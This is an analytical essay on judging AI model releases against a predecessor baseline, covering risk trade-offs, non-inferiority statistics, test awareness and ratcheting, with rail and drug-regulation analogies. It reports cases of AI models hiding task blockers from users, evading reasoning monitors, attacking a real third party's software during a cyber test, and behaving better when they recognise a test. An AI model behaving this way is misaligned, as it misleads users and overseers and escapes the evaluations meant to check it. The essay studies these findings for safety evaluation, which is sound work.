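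The division is reliable only if the new ability does not affect the old hazards, but it may. Suppose both models sometimes obey malicious instructions hidden on web pages. The predecessor does so twice in every million tasks and causes $1,000 of damage each time, usually by leaking an email. The new model does so only once in a million tasks, but causes $50,000 of damage because it can break into other computers. The hazard is half as frequent, yet the expected damage has risen from $2,000 to $50,000 per million tasks. The developer therefore has to check whether the new ability makes each old hazard more frequent or more severe before treating that hazard as carried over.

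Railway engineers can trace how the parts of a train are connected. If new doors share no wiring or software with the brakes, the old evidence about the brakes still holds. Language models lack this separation, because training one to write better code changes parameters that it also uses to answer questions about medicine. Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on where to draw the boundaries of AI systems that other companies build into their products, and they warn of blind spots where the parts meet.

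A developer can separate a change from the rest of the system more easily if the change is outside the model. If it adds a tool for sending payments and leaves the model's parameters alone, it can switch the tool off and confirm that the rest works as before. It still has to test the tool together with the assistant's other abilities, since an assistant that reads emails and sends payments can pay a fraudulent invoice it receives. Retraining the model weakens the old evidence for every hazard, including those that seem unrelated to the new ability.

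The developer also has to notice that an ability is new. If it misses one, it will treat the related hazards as old by default and give them the lightest review. METR's doubts about Anthropic's July models show how long a disagreement over a threshold can last. It would be safer to treat a hazard as new unless the developer can show that it carries over. This would add little work for the shop's assistant, but it could put most of a retrained flagship model's serious hazards back into the full analysis.

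## Whether a gain on one risk can offset a loss on another

A new model will often be safer than its predecessor on some hazards and less safe on others. Suppose emails sent to the wrong person fall from 8 to 4 per million uses, while deletions of files with no backup rise from 1 to 3. The total falls from 9 to 7, so the new model passes a rule that compares totals, such as GAMAB. It fails a rule that compares each hazard separately, like the one in the EU rail regulation, because deletions have tripled.

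### Totals and separate hazards

A total of 7 treats a misdirected email and a lost file as equally bad. If one case of A does harm *s*ₐ and one case of B does harm *s*ᵦ, the new model is no worse in total only if

4*s*ₐ + 3*s*ᵦ ≤ 8*s*ₐ + *s*ᵦ, which simplifies to *s*ᵦ ≤ 2*s*ₐ

If a misdirected email costs $100 and a lost file costs $500, expected harm per million uses rises from $1,300 to $1,900, so the model also fails a comparison of total harm. Two people can therefore accept the same test results but disagree about the release if only one of them thinks a lost file is more than twice as bad as a misdirected email.

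Comparing hazards separately avoids having to weigh emails against files. But it would block the new model even if the files were worthless, and customers would keep sending eight misdirected emails per million uses. The rule also gets harder to pass as the list of hazards grows. If a new model has an independent 90% chance of being no worse on each of 20 hazards, it has only a 12% chance of being no worse on all of them. A developer could get round this by listing emails and files together as "office mistakes", but that would bring back the comparison of totals.

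The EU's Code of Practice also treats risks separately. Under Measure 1.2 of its safety chapter, developers who sign the Code commit to identifying a model's systemic risks and analysing each one before deciding whether the risks are acceptable. They must also describe in advance the safeguards each risk tier would require. A model that reaches a higher tier for cyberattacks therefore needs the matching safeguards even if it has become safer in biology. But the Code's categories are broad, so within cyber risk the developer still has to weigh attacks on hospitals against attacks on banks.

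### The mixed results of GPT-6.2

OpenAI's latest models also improved on one risk and worsened on another. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses the heading "Blocker Deception" for this problem. For example, an agent that couldn't open the sales figures for March might hand over an annual report without mentioning that March is missing.

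Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through the other changes that OpenAI reports. Together they give this picture of GPT-6.2 Astra:

| Risk or behaviour | Change from GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Improper actions in simulated workplace tasks | Better |
| Most other alignment tests | About the same |
| Mentioning known obstacles | Worse |
| Resistance to jailbreaks (tricks that get round safeguards) | Worse at first, then partly repaired |
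| Evading monitors that read the model's reasoning | Worse in some tests |
| Ability in cybersecurity | Higher, which increases the potential for misuse |

A rule that compares each risk separately would fail the model at least for leaving obstacles unmentioned. Under the rail regulation, OpenAI would then need an additional safeguard for that hazard or a different justification. It has such a safeguard in Codex, its coding agent, where added instructions substantially reduce the omissions. A company that builds its own product on the model may have to write similar instructions itself. The Code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models would not apply. OpenAI calls these its most capable released models for cybersecurity tasks, so they would fail the benchmark test.

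Nobody can apply a rule about totals to the test results alone, because the tests deliberately create situations that may be rare in real work. These invented figures show what else OpenAI would need to know:

| | Improper actions | Unmentioned obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Real tasks in which the situation arises | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Failures in that situation, old model | 10% | 10% |
| Failures in that situation, new model | 6% | 20% |
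| Failures per 10,000 real tasks, old model | 10 | 100 |
| Failures per 10,000 real tasks, new model | 6 | 200 |

The new model takes 4 fewer improper actions but leaves out 100 more obstacles. If the test compares total harm, the model passes only if an improper action is at least 25 times as harmful as an omission. That is quite possible if the improper action exposes customers' medical records and the omission delays somebody by ten minutes.

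Even the right weights would not be enough if one failure makes another worse. Suppose monitors catch 80% of the old model's improper actions in time but only 60% of the new model's, because the new model is better at evading them. If the old model took 10 improper actions and the new one takes 6, the number that get through rises from 2 to 2.4, so the apparent gain is a loss. An agent that hides obstacles could have a similar effect, because people can't correct a problem they don't know about.

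OpenAI released both models, so it evidently doesn't require every measured behaviour to be at least as good as before. It did respond to the weaker resistance to jailbreaks by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse, which Mowshowitz considers a partial remedy. If the models now refuse more, some honest security researchers will lose help they used to get.

### The choices behind a single score

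Developers often add up different errors without presenting the result as a sum, as when they report an accuracy score, the share of answers a model gets right. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) examine the EU AI Act's requirement that "high-risk" systems, such as many medical ones, achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". They identify four choices that somebody has to make before a score can justify a release: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and where to set the threshold.

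Their example is an app that claims to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Because melanoma is so rare, an app that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. In a hypothetical group of 100,000 people, 200 have melanoma. The app that always says no is wrong only about those 200, so its accuracy is 99.8%. A real detector finds 180 of the cancers, but it misses 20 and wrongly alarms 1,000 healthy people. Those 1,020 errors lower its accuracy to about 99.0%.

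The useless app wins because accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed cancer is as bad as *w* false alarms, the detector is better whenever

20*w* + 1,000 < 200*w*

This holds for any *w* above about 5.6, and few doctors would set *w* lower. Using different data can also reverse the result. In a clinic where 200 of 1,000 patients have melanoma, the same detector would miss 20 cancers and raise about 8 false alarms. It would be 97.2% accurate, compared with 80% for the app that always outputs "no".

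The AI Act doesn't fix any of these choices. Developers of high-risk systems must list their metrics and explain why they suit the system, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the forthcoming European standards to leave the hard value judgements largely to developers. They also criticise machine-learning researchers for often comparing models with one another when the question is whether a model is good enough for a particular job. A new melanoma app could miss more cancers than its predecessor but still score higher on accuracy because it raises fewer false alarms, and a regulator that saw only the two accuracy scores would approve it.

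### Who bears the harm

A total can also hide a transfer of risk from one group of people to another. Suppose an old melanoma detector misses 10% of cancers in everyone, and a new one misses 6% in people with light skin and 25% in people with dark skin. A health service has 900 melanoma patients with light skin and 100 with dark skin:

| Patients | Cancers missed by the old detector | Cancers missed by the new detector |
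|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 90 | 54 |
| Dark skin | 10 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 79 |

The new detector misses 21 fewer cancers, but people with dark skin are now two and a half times as likely to have theirs missed. The AI Act requires technical documentation to give accuracy for relevant groups as well as overall, which makes such a difference easier to notice but doesn't settle whether it is acceptable. The health service could avoid the trade-off here by using the old detector for patients with dark skin and the new one for everyone else.

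A general-purpose model often poses some risks mainly to its customers and others to strangers. If an agent fails to mention a missing file, the harm falls mainly on the customer, who chose the product and can switch to another. But if a criminal gets round the safeguards, the victim may never have used the model. If the developer adds these risks together, a lower risk to customers can offset a higher risk to strangers.

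Supporters of adding up gains and losses can reply that the same people will not always lose. If each release harms a random few and helps many more, nearly everyone comes out ahead over a series of releases. This argument works well for mistakes in routine office work, which could happen to anybody. It is much weaker where the same group loses each time, as patients with dark skin would if every new detector were trained mostly on pictures of light skin. The gains also don't help the people who lose unless somebody compensates them, and people whose office software has improved don't compensate fraud victims.

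### Many minor harms and one catastrophe

The disagreement is sharpest when a release would prevent many minor harms but slightly raise the chance of a disaster. Suppose a new model would prevent 1,000 minor accidents a year, each costing $1,000, saving $1 million a year, but would also raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe costing $100 billion.

| Added yearly chance of catastrophe | Added expected harm per year | Result on totals |
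|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $100,000 | Pass |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 million | Break even |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | Fail |

People who would allow the trade in the first row point out that the minor accidents have real victims. A rule against any increase in catastrophic risk would block almost every more capable model, since almost any new ability could help somebody do something terrible. Societies also accept such trades elsewhere. A government could prevent many road deaths with a national speed limit of 20 miles per hour, but none does, because everyone else's journeys would take too long.

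One objection is that nobody can tell which row applies. The developer can count minor accidents quite precisely, but nobody has enough experience of AI catastrophes to choose between estimates that differ by a factor of 100. A developer that wants to release the model will be tempted to choose the first row. Minor accidents are also easier to put right. A company can pay for a lost file and fix the fault, but it can't do the same after a pandemic.

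A more philosophical objection is that minor harms to many people don't add up to one very serious harm. Forty years contain about 21 million minutes, so if harms simply add up, sparing 21 million people a minute's annoyance each is worth about as much as giving one person another 40 years of life. Many people find that absurd, but the speed limit example suggests that they accept something close to it in practice, at least when they don't know who will die.

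The developer may be able to avoid trading one risk for another. The Code's signatories recognise in its recitals that progress in safety includes targeted methods that reduce a danger while keeping a model's benefits, such as lowering biological risk without unduly weakening the model's use in medicine. They also acknowledge that such precision takes more technical effort. A developer that says it must accept a higher chance of catastrophe to prevent minor accidents should first have to show that it has tried to prevent them without raising that chance.

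If the trade is unavoidable, combining a fixed limit with offsetting seems better than using either alone. The developer would have to keep catastrophic risk below the limit, whatever else improved, but could offset minor harms against one another. The French guide for metros and trams similarly doesn't let builders offset more collective accidents with fewer individual ones. The line between catastrophic and minor harms would be somewhat arbitrary. If a regulator used the figure in California's SB 53, which covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, a developer could offset an increase in attacks that kill 40 people but not in attacks that kill 60.

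### Harm per use and total harm

Any of these comparisons can give a different result if the new model changes how much people use AI. A model with half its predecessor's error rate and three times the use causes 50% more harm, because ½ × 3 = 1.5. It would pass a rule against raising the error rate but fail a rule against raising total harm.

AI use is growing fast enough that total harm can rise even when the rate per use falls. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). If each person uses the app as much as before, the rate of harm has to fall by 35% to keep the total from rising. The model at the start of this section reduced the combined rate by only 22%, from 9 to 7 incidents per million uses. At those rates, if each Gemini user made one such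 use a month, the total would rise from 5,850 to 7,000 incidents a month, even though the model passed the comparison of combined rates.

Very small rates also affect many people when a model is widely used. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. If each of them gave the model one relevant task a week, the increase in hazard B from 1 to 3 per million would mean 2,400 more lost files every week. User numbers probably understate the growth in use, because a person who once asked a chatbot a few questions may now have an agent working all day.

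Under the Code's recitals, developers consider current adoption rates when they identify systemic risks, and Measure 1.2 lists wider user access as one possible trigger for new, lighter tests. These provisions lead to more assessment, but they don't require total harm to stay level as use grows.

### What the extra use replaces

A new model can cause more errors than its predecessor without increasing overall harm, because some of its extra use replaces something riskier, such as a tired colleague, an older model or a guess. For example, a predecessor might handle a million tasks a month and cause 10 harmful errors. Its successor causes 5 per million but handles three million tasks, so it causes 15. If 800,000 of the extra two million tasks would otherwise have gone to people or tools that cause 10 errors per million, they would have led to 8 errors. Without the successor there would have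 been 18 errors in total, so the release prevents 3 a month.

More generally, let *r* be the predecessor's error rate, *h* the error rate of the alternatives, and *p* the share of the extra use that replaces them. With half the error rate and three times the use, the release reduces total harm if

*p* × *h* > *r*/4

For total harm to fall, more than a quarter of the extra use has to replace the alternatives if they are as error-prone as the predecessor. If they are twice as error-prone, the threshold falls to an eighth. If all the extra use is new, *p* is zero and total harm rises. The benefits of the new work may still justify that increase, but the developer has to make that case and can't claim that the release makes anybody safer.

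The developer's logs can supply *r* and the successor's error rate, but not *p* or *h*, because they don't record what people would have done without the model. A company with many offices could find out by giving the new agent to half of them, chosen at random, and counting every serious error in both groups, whether a person, an old tool or the agent made it. Dividing the errors by the amount of useful work done would also show whether the offices with the agent had more errors only because they did more work. Such a trial would miss harm to people outside the company. To study fraud, a developer could release the model in some countries a few months before others and compare reports from banks and the police, although criminals in the later countries may use accounts from elsewhere.

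## Whether tests can show that a model is no worse than its baseline

Most of the examples so far treat failure rates as known. In practice, a developer has to estimate them from a limited number of tests, so a more dangerous model can by chance look as safe as the one it replaces. The model may also behave differently in tests than in real use.

### Why "no significant difference" proves little

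Suppose a developer runs 500 tests on each of two models. The old model's true failure rate is 1% and the new one's is 2%, so the developer can expect about 5 failures from the old model and 10 from the new one. With so few failures, a standard significance test would miss the difference about three times in four. The developer could then truthfully report that it had found no significant difference, although the new model fails twice as often.

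If tests find no statistically significant difference between a model and its baseline, that means only that the data don't rule out equal safety. If a regulator accepted this result as proof that the model is no worse, developers would have a reason to test as little as possible, because almost any model would pass with 20 tests.

Medicine has a better method, the non-inferiority trial. A new drug may be cheaper or easier to take than an existing one, so its maker needs to show only that it isn't much worse. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) explains that companies usually choose this design when they can't show superiority. For example, they can't compare a new drug with a placebo in patients with a serious infection, because it would be wrong to leave those patients untreated.

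The company chooses a margin and must show that the new drug is not worse than the existing one by more than that margin. The EU's medicines regulator, EMA, requires the whole confidence interval for the difference to lie on the right side of the margin. This shifts the burden of proof to the company, because a small or careless trial produces a wide interval, so the drug fails. The FDA guidance concerns effectiveness, but a draft EMA guideline also covers non-inferiority of risk profiles, which is closer to what an AI developer would have to show.

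These invented results use a margin of 0.2 percentage points and an upper bound that the true difference exceeds only 5% of the time:

| Tests per model | Old model's failures | New model's failures | Upper bound on the increase, in points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 5 | 1.03 | Not shown |
| 30,600 | 306 | 306 | 0.13 | Pass |
| 30,600 | 306 | 340 | 0.25 | Not shown |
| 200,000 | 2,000 | 2,200 | 0.15 | Pass |

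The model in the last row passes even though it is almost certainly worse than its predecessor, because the margin allows a small increase in failures. An increase of 0.2 percentage points could mean 2,000 more failures over a million tasks, and such increases can add up over several releases.

EMA wants companies to justify the margin on clinical and statistical grounds, and says no rule can cover every case. A drug company can set the margin at a fraction of the old drug's benefit over no treatment. An AI developer has no such starting point for the harm its model causes. To justify a margin, it needs at least a rough idea of how bad each failure is, and so some estimate of absolute risk.

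### How many tests a developer needs

Suppose both models really fail 1% of the time. The developer wants at most a 5% chance of passing a model that is worse by the full margin, and an 80% chance of passing one that is equally safe, which statisticians call 80% power. With margin *δ* and failure rate *p*, the number of independent tests for each model is about

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *δ*² = 6.18 × 0.0198 / 0.002² ≈ 30,600

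The two numbers in the first bracket come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The EMA's stricter standard of 2.5% would raise the number of tests to about 38,900. At 5%, halving the margin would quadruple the original number to about 122,000, because the margin is squared. If failures occur once in 10,000 tasks and the margin is again a fifth of that rate, each model needs about 3.1 million tests.

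The new coding agent takes 4 destructive actions per 10,000 tasks, and its predecessor takes 5. To have an 80% chance of showing that the new agent is better by any margin, the developer would have to run about 556,000 tasks on each.

If a model never fails in *n* tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, since a model with that rate would pass all *n* tests only 5% of the time. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. If the model fails once, the developer needs about 47,000 tests in total.

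The tests behind recent releases vary widely in size. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) forecasts misbehaviour by simulating deployment on internal coding work, using the more than 54,000 tasks in the comparison described earlier. If each model attempted every task, the sample is large enough for the first calculation but only a tenth of the size needed for the coding agents. If a kind of failure never occurred in that many tasks, its true rate is probably below 1 in 18,000. Flags for severe misbehaviour halved from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, but this is hard to interpret without the counts, because chance could easily explain a fall from 10 flags to 5 but not one from 200 to 100.

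Tests of long, difficult agent tasks can be much smaller. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. Cost is one reason for small samples. At $10 a run, 30,600 runs on each of two models would cost $612,000. Limited time is another reason, especially for outside testers. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) states that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, got access to the model on October 26 and delivered its preliminary findings four days later.

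### Models that recognise a test

More tests don't help if a model behaves well only because it has noticed that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, ran into this problem after the incident that Anthropic assessed. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test with internet access, Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

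To find out whether other models would do the same, AISI built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model has to solve a cybersecurity challenge and has already failed several times. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report how often each model went as far as attempting an attack on somebody outside the challenge, with its cyber safeguards switched off:

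| Model, by developer and in order of release | Attempted an attack | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
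| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

The fall from 60% to 0.3% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 is far too large to be due to chance. But the newer Anthropic models also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. AISI therefore can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

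To check for this, the institute's researchers searched each model's full written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test, and afterwards asked the models what they thought the exercise was for. Mythos 5 recognised a test of alignment in 45% of its answers, and the newer Anthropic models recognised one much more often.

A simple calculation gives a sense of how much recognition could explain. If a model never attacks when it recognises the test, and attacks at a rate *u* when it doesn't, its measured rate is

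(1 − share of runs recognised) × *u*

If a model behaves dangerously only when it doesn't recognise the test, Mythos 5's score of 60%, with no recognition in 98% of runs, means it behaved dangerously in about 61% of those runs. If Mythos 5.1 were just as dangerous when it didn't recognise the test, it would have to recognise the test in 99.5% of runs to score 0.3%. Some of the improvement is therefore probably real. But a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and nobody can say how much of the fall would carry over to real work.

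The researchers also looked at why models stopped, which the scores don't show. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack where attacking was easier.

In another experiment, AISI replayed the original incident in a simulation, with up to 16 added pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and had no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, but when the researchers asked it directly, it often said that the attack would harm a real person. A developer that compared only the models' answers to such questions would have learned little about how the models behave.

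A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may also behave worse than it would in real use, because it thinks nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. This may partly explain why two tests of similar behaviour rank OpenAI's models in opposite orders. In the OpenAI test described earlier, Sol often exceeded its authority and Astra never did, while in AISI's simulations Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol. OpenAI could cite the first result to argue that Astra is safer than its predecessor, and a critic could cite the second to argue the opposite.

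A single sentence can change the size of an apparent improvement. In a small experiment that its author calls tentative, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured how often two Claude models took a forbidden shortcut, with and without a line mentioning that the task was part of a test of agent behaviour:

| | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Apparent improvement |
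|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% | 40% |
| With the line | 53% | 7% | 87% |

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was wrong. A newer model that is better at guessing a test's purpose could therefore improve on its predecessor's results without behaving any better in real work.

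Unknown errors may not cancel out when a developer compares two of its own models, and comparisons with competitors' models have the same problem. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

### What an average score hides

Even when a model behaves the same on a test as on any other task, its average score may not show how unreliable it is. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google with questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The researchers kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved the original, and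 they chose questions that at least one AI model had already got wrong.

Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The usual score is the share of answers that are correct. The stricter score is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of the four questions in a family four times.

| Model | Single answers correct | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
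| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Opus 5.5 by less than 7 points on the first measure and by more than 29 on the second. Part of the wider gap arises because small error rates add up over repeated answers. A model with an independent 1% chance of error on each answer would make at least one mistake in 16 answers about 15% of the time. But the stricter second measure is more relevant for an agent that does the same job all day without supervision.

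The questions are harder for models than ordinary work because the researchers selected them for past failures, so the results don't measure how often models fail in use. The results also don't show that people are more consistent than models. Four people answered each original question once, so Wei and colleagues' doubts about human baselines still apply. On the questions in the final benchmark, people were right 90.8% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time.

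The study also shows why the required tests have to be independent. Each model gave 3,264 answers. If these were independent, a score of 97.8% would have an uncertainty of about half a point either way. The published uncertainty is 1.5 points, which is what about 370 independent answers would give. A model that misreads a picture once will often misread it again, so repeating a question adds much less information than asking a new one.

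The wording of a test can also affect its results. *Measured or Real?* (2026) gave 15 models the same 2,365 easy science questions in 32 formats, varying the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. Results from one format did not reliably show which questions were difficult for a model, but the average over all 32 did for every model that did better than guessing. If a developer tests two models with a single prompt, one may score higher only because the prompt suits it better.

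### Tests that are too easy, or that change

A test on which both models score perfectly can't show which is safer. In SecureBio's assessment, every version of GPT-6.2 Astra with full safeguards refused a set of dangerous biology requests. With the external filters switched off, an early version rarely refused them, unlike GPT-6 Astra. The filters had hidden the loss of a second layer of protection, the model's own refusals. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. Comparison with the earlier model revealed the problem only because SecureBio had access to a version that customers never get.

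Tests also get easier as their answers spread. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test in which models search the web for obscure information. Papers and blog posts had leaked some of the answers, and in some cases the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers. A newer model may therefore do better than its predecessor only because it takes the test later. Kelly and colleagues keep about 80% of their questions private for this reason.

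Developers replace tests that have become too easy, but this can invalidate comparisons with older models. OpenAI's September system card has a section called "Coding Deception", while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from October, has one called "Blocker Deception". If the test changed along with its name, the September results can't serve as a baseline for October's.

The same test can give different results under different settings. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 answers right in 63.1% of cases at low reasoning effort and 80.5% at high effort. That 17-point gap is about twice the difference between GPT-6 Astra and its successor. AISI has also found that giving agents more computing power changes their measured abilities, and even how fast the frontier seems to move. If a developer gives its new model more time to think than the old one had, the comparison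 measures the effect of the extra time as well as the difference between the models.

Outsiders may not be able to repeat the old test. Before Kelly and colleagues could evaluate Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google withdrew it and redirected its traffic to a newer model. A developer can usually buy access to a competitor's model and compare ordinary answers, but it can't switch off the safeguards or read the full reasoning, both of which AISI needed to do for its investigation. So the developer can't tell whether the model behaved well because it was safe, because a filter stopped it or because it recognised the test.

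### How developers can narrow the uncertainty

Supporters of comparison can reply that these problems call for better tests, and that even imperfect tests reveal large differences. A few dozen runs would distinguish a model that attacks in 60% of cases from one that almost never does.

For smaller differences, a developer can give both models identical tasks and count only those on which one fails and the other doesn't. Suppose each model fails 1% of tasks, and they fail together on 0.8%. Each then fails alone on 0.2%, and with the same margin and error rates as before, the number of tasks falls to

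*n* = 6.18 × (0.002 + 0.002) / 0.002² ≈ 6,200

That is a fifth of the 30,600 tests each model needed before. The reduction depends on how much the failures overlap, and Kelly and colleagues found that different models tend to fail on the same variants. Pairing works only if the developer keeps a copy of the old model. AISI has also released a tool that makes better use of a limited number of tests by continuing where results are uncertain and stopping where they are precise enough.

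Real work provides far more evidence than any test. If the developer of the coding agents randomly split two million monthly tasks evenly between the two agents, each would reach the 556,000 tasks in about 17 days. The models would also be doing real jobs, so their ability to recognise tests would matter much less. OpenAI has started to track the gap between its tests and real use, which could show how far to trust the next model's test results.

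Gathering this evidence exposes customers to harm. In those 17 days the new agent would take about 220 destructive actions. This is tolerable if the old agent would have taken 280 in its place, but the developer doesn't know that when the trial begins. The developer could start with a small share of the tasks and stop early if failures mount. That doesn't help with catastrophes, where even one failure is too many, or with open-weight models, because the developer can't stop the trial.

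## How repeated comparison can shift the accepted level of risk

Even a well-measured comparison has to allow a margin of difference, because no number of tests can prove that two models are exactly equally safe. One small margin does little harm, but under a rolling baseline every release gets a new margin, measured from the previous release, so small permitted increases in risk can add up. This gradual shift in the accepted level of risk is called ratcheting. It can also go the other way, with requirements that keep getting stricter however great the burden.

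### The arithmetic of drift

If each release may be worse than the one before by a share *d*, then after *k* releases the risk can reach

(1 + *d*)ᵏ × the original risk

At 5% the risk doubles in about 14 releases, although every release passed its comparison.

| Releases | Risk at 1% per release | Risk at 5% | Risk at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.05 times the original | 1.28 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.63 | 2.59 |
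| 20 | 1.22 | 2.65 | 6.73 |
| 30 | 1.35 | 4.32 | 17.4 |

After 14 successive increases of 5%, the coding agent's rate of 4 destructive actions per 10,000 tasks could reach 7.9, almost the rate of the careless competitor in the same example. A company that launches a flagship every two months would take 28 months to make those 14 steps. If Anthropic and OpenAI each compared every new flagship with the other's latest, the 14 models they released between them in the first 265 days of 2026 would have been enough for the same increase.

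A margin in percentage points lets the risk rise in a straight line instead. With a starting failure rate of 1% and a margin of 0.2 points per release, the rate can reach 2% after five releases and 3% after ten.

Comparing every release with the first one prevents this, because each new agent then passes only if its rate is at most 1.05 × 4 = 4.2.

These figures are upper limits, not forecasts. If some releases are a little worse and others a little better, the changes largely cancel out. But there is reason to expect developers to use their margins, because safeguards cost money and annoy honest customers. A developer allowed to weaken them by 5% therefore has some reason to do so. Choosing the version with the best test score also biases the comparison. If a developer tests five equally safe versions 30,600 times each, with a true failure rate of 1%, the version with the best score will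 on average look about 0.07 percentage points safer than it is. A slightly worse model can therefore pass as an equal. A margin of zero doesn't remove the problem if the developer only has to find no significant difference, since small tests can miss even a doubling of the failure rate.

### When every improvement becomes the new minimum

*Risk acceptance criteria*, a set of teaching slides by Haugen and Rausand, describes GAMAB as requiring continuous improvement in new systems. That seems too strong, because a railway could build a hundred identical lines and each would be at least as good as the last. The requirement rises only when somebody builds a safer system that becomes the reference, or when good practice advances. French law takes account of both, and STRMTG describes the aim as "non-regression".

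A rule that each new model must be at least as safe as the last can give developers a reason to withhold safety improvements. Suppose the engineers behind the coding agent find a way to cut its rate from 4 to 2 destructive actions per 10,000 tasks. They also expect their next model, which will be far more useful, to have a rate of 3. If they release the improvement now, they won't be able to release the next model, because its rate will be higher. If they withhold the improvement, the next model will pass easily. At a million tasks a month, withholding it for a year would result in 2,400 more destructive actions.

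The rule also applies regardless of cost. Suppose the agent reaches a rate of 2 only because people check its work, at $50 million a year. The checks prevent 2,400 losses of $500 each, or $1.2 million of damage. Under ALARP, the British principle of weighing precautions against their cost, the developer could argue that the checks are grossly disproportionate in cost and drop them. Under a strict ratchet, the developer has to keep them or find something equally effective, because 2 is now the standard.

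Showing that a new model is no worse than the last one also becomes more expensive as models get safer. If the margin stays at a fifth of the failure rate, halving that rate roughly doubles the number of tests a developer needs.

Old systems can stay in service without passing any comparison. Suppose a city's old tram line causes 15 deaths a century, the best recent lines cause 5, and the city can only afford a new line that would cause 8. If new lines must match the best recent ones, the city may keep its old line.

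French practice weakens the ratchet. STRMTG lets builders justify departures from newer good practice, and it freezes the standards that apply to a new system once the builder has submitted an early safety file, so a standard that appears during construction doesn't force a redesign.

There is little direct evidence that GAMAB makes railways hold back safety improvements. Université Gustave Eiffel, a French university, describes safety as both the strength and the weakness of the railways, because very demanding methods of proving it now slow innovation. This criticism concerns rail safety in general and would apply equally to a fixed limit with heavy paperwork.

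*Questions raised on the design of the "dead-man" device installed on trams* (Foot and Doniol-Shaw, 2008) describes a more specific case. The French manufacturer Lohr had designed the Translohr, a rubber-tyred tram that a driver could either run along a guide rail or steer like a bus. In 2003, France replaced explicit equipment standards for trams with the GAME principle. Because the new procedure was complex and nobody was sure how to evaluate the level of safety, Lohr gave up the steering mode and compared its vehicle with the Citadis, a conventional tram. The need for a comparison did narrow the design, although the steering mode was a convenience and not a safety improvement.

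Foot and Doniol-Shaw also found that comparison encourages copying. The Translohr needed a dead-man device, which stops the tram if the driver collapses. Lohr used push-buttons like those on French trains and copied the timing from the Citadis, so the emergency brake comes on if the driver holds the button for more than 15 seconds or releases it for more than 4. But the Translohr's driver controls its speed with pedals, and in over a hundred years of electric trams no manufacturer had combined pedals with a hand-operated dead-man device. Since the authorities had already approved the parts on other vehicles, nobody noticed that the combination was new.

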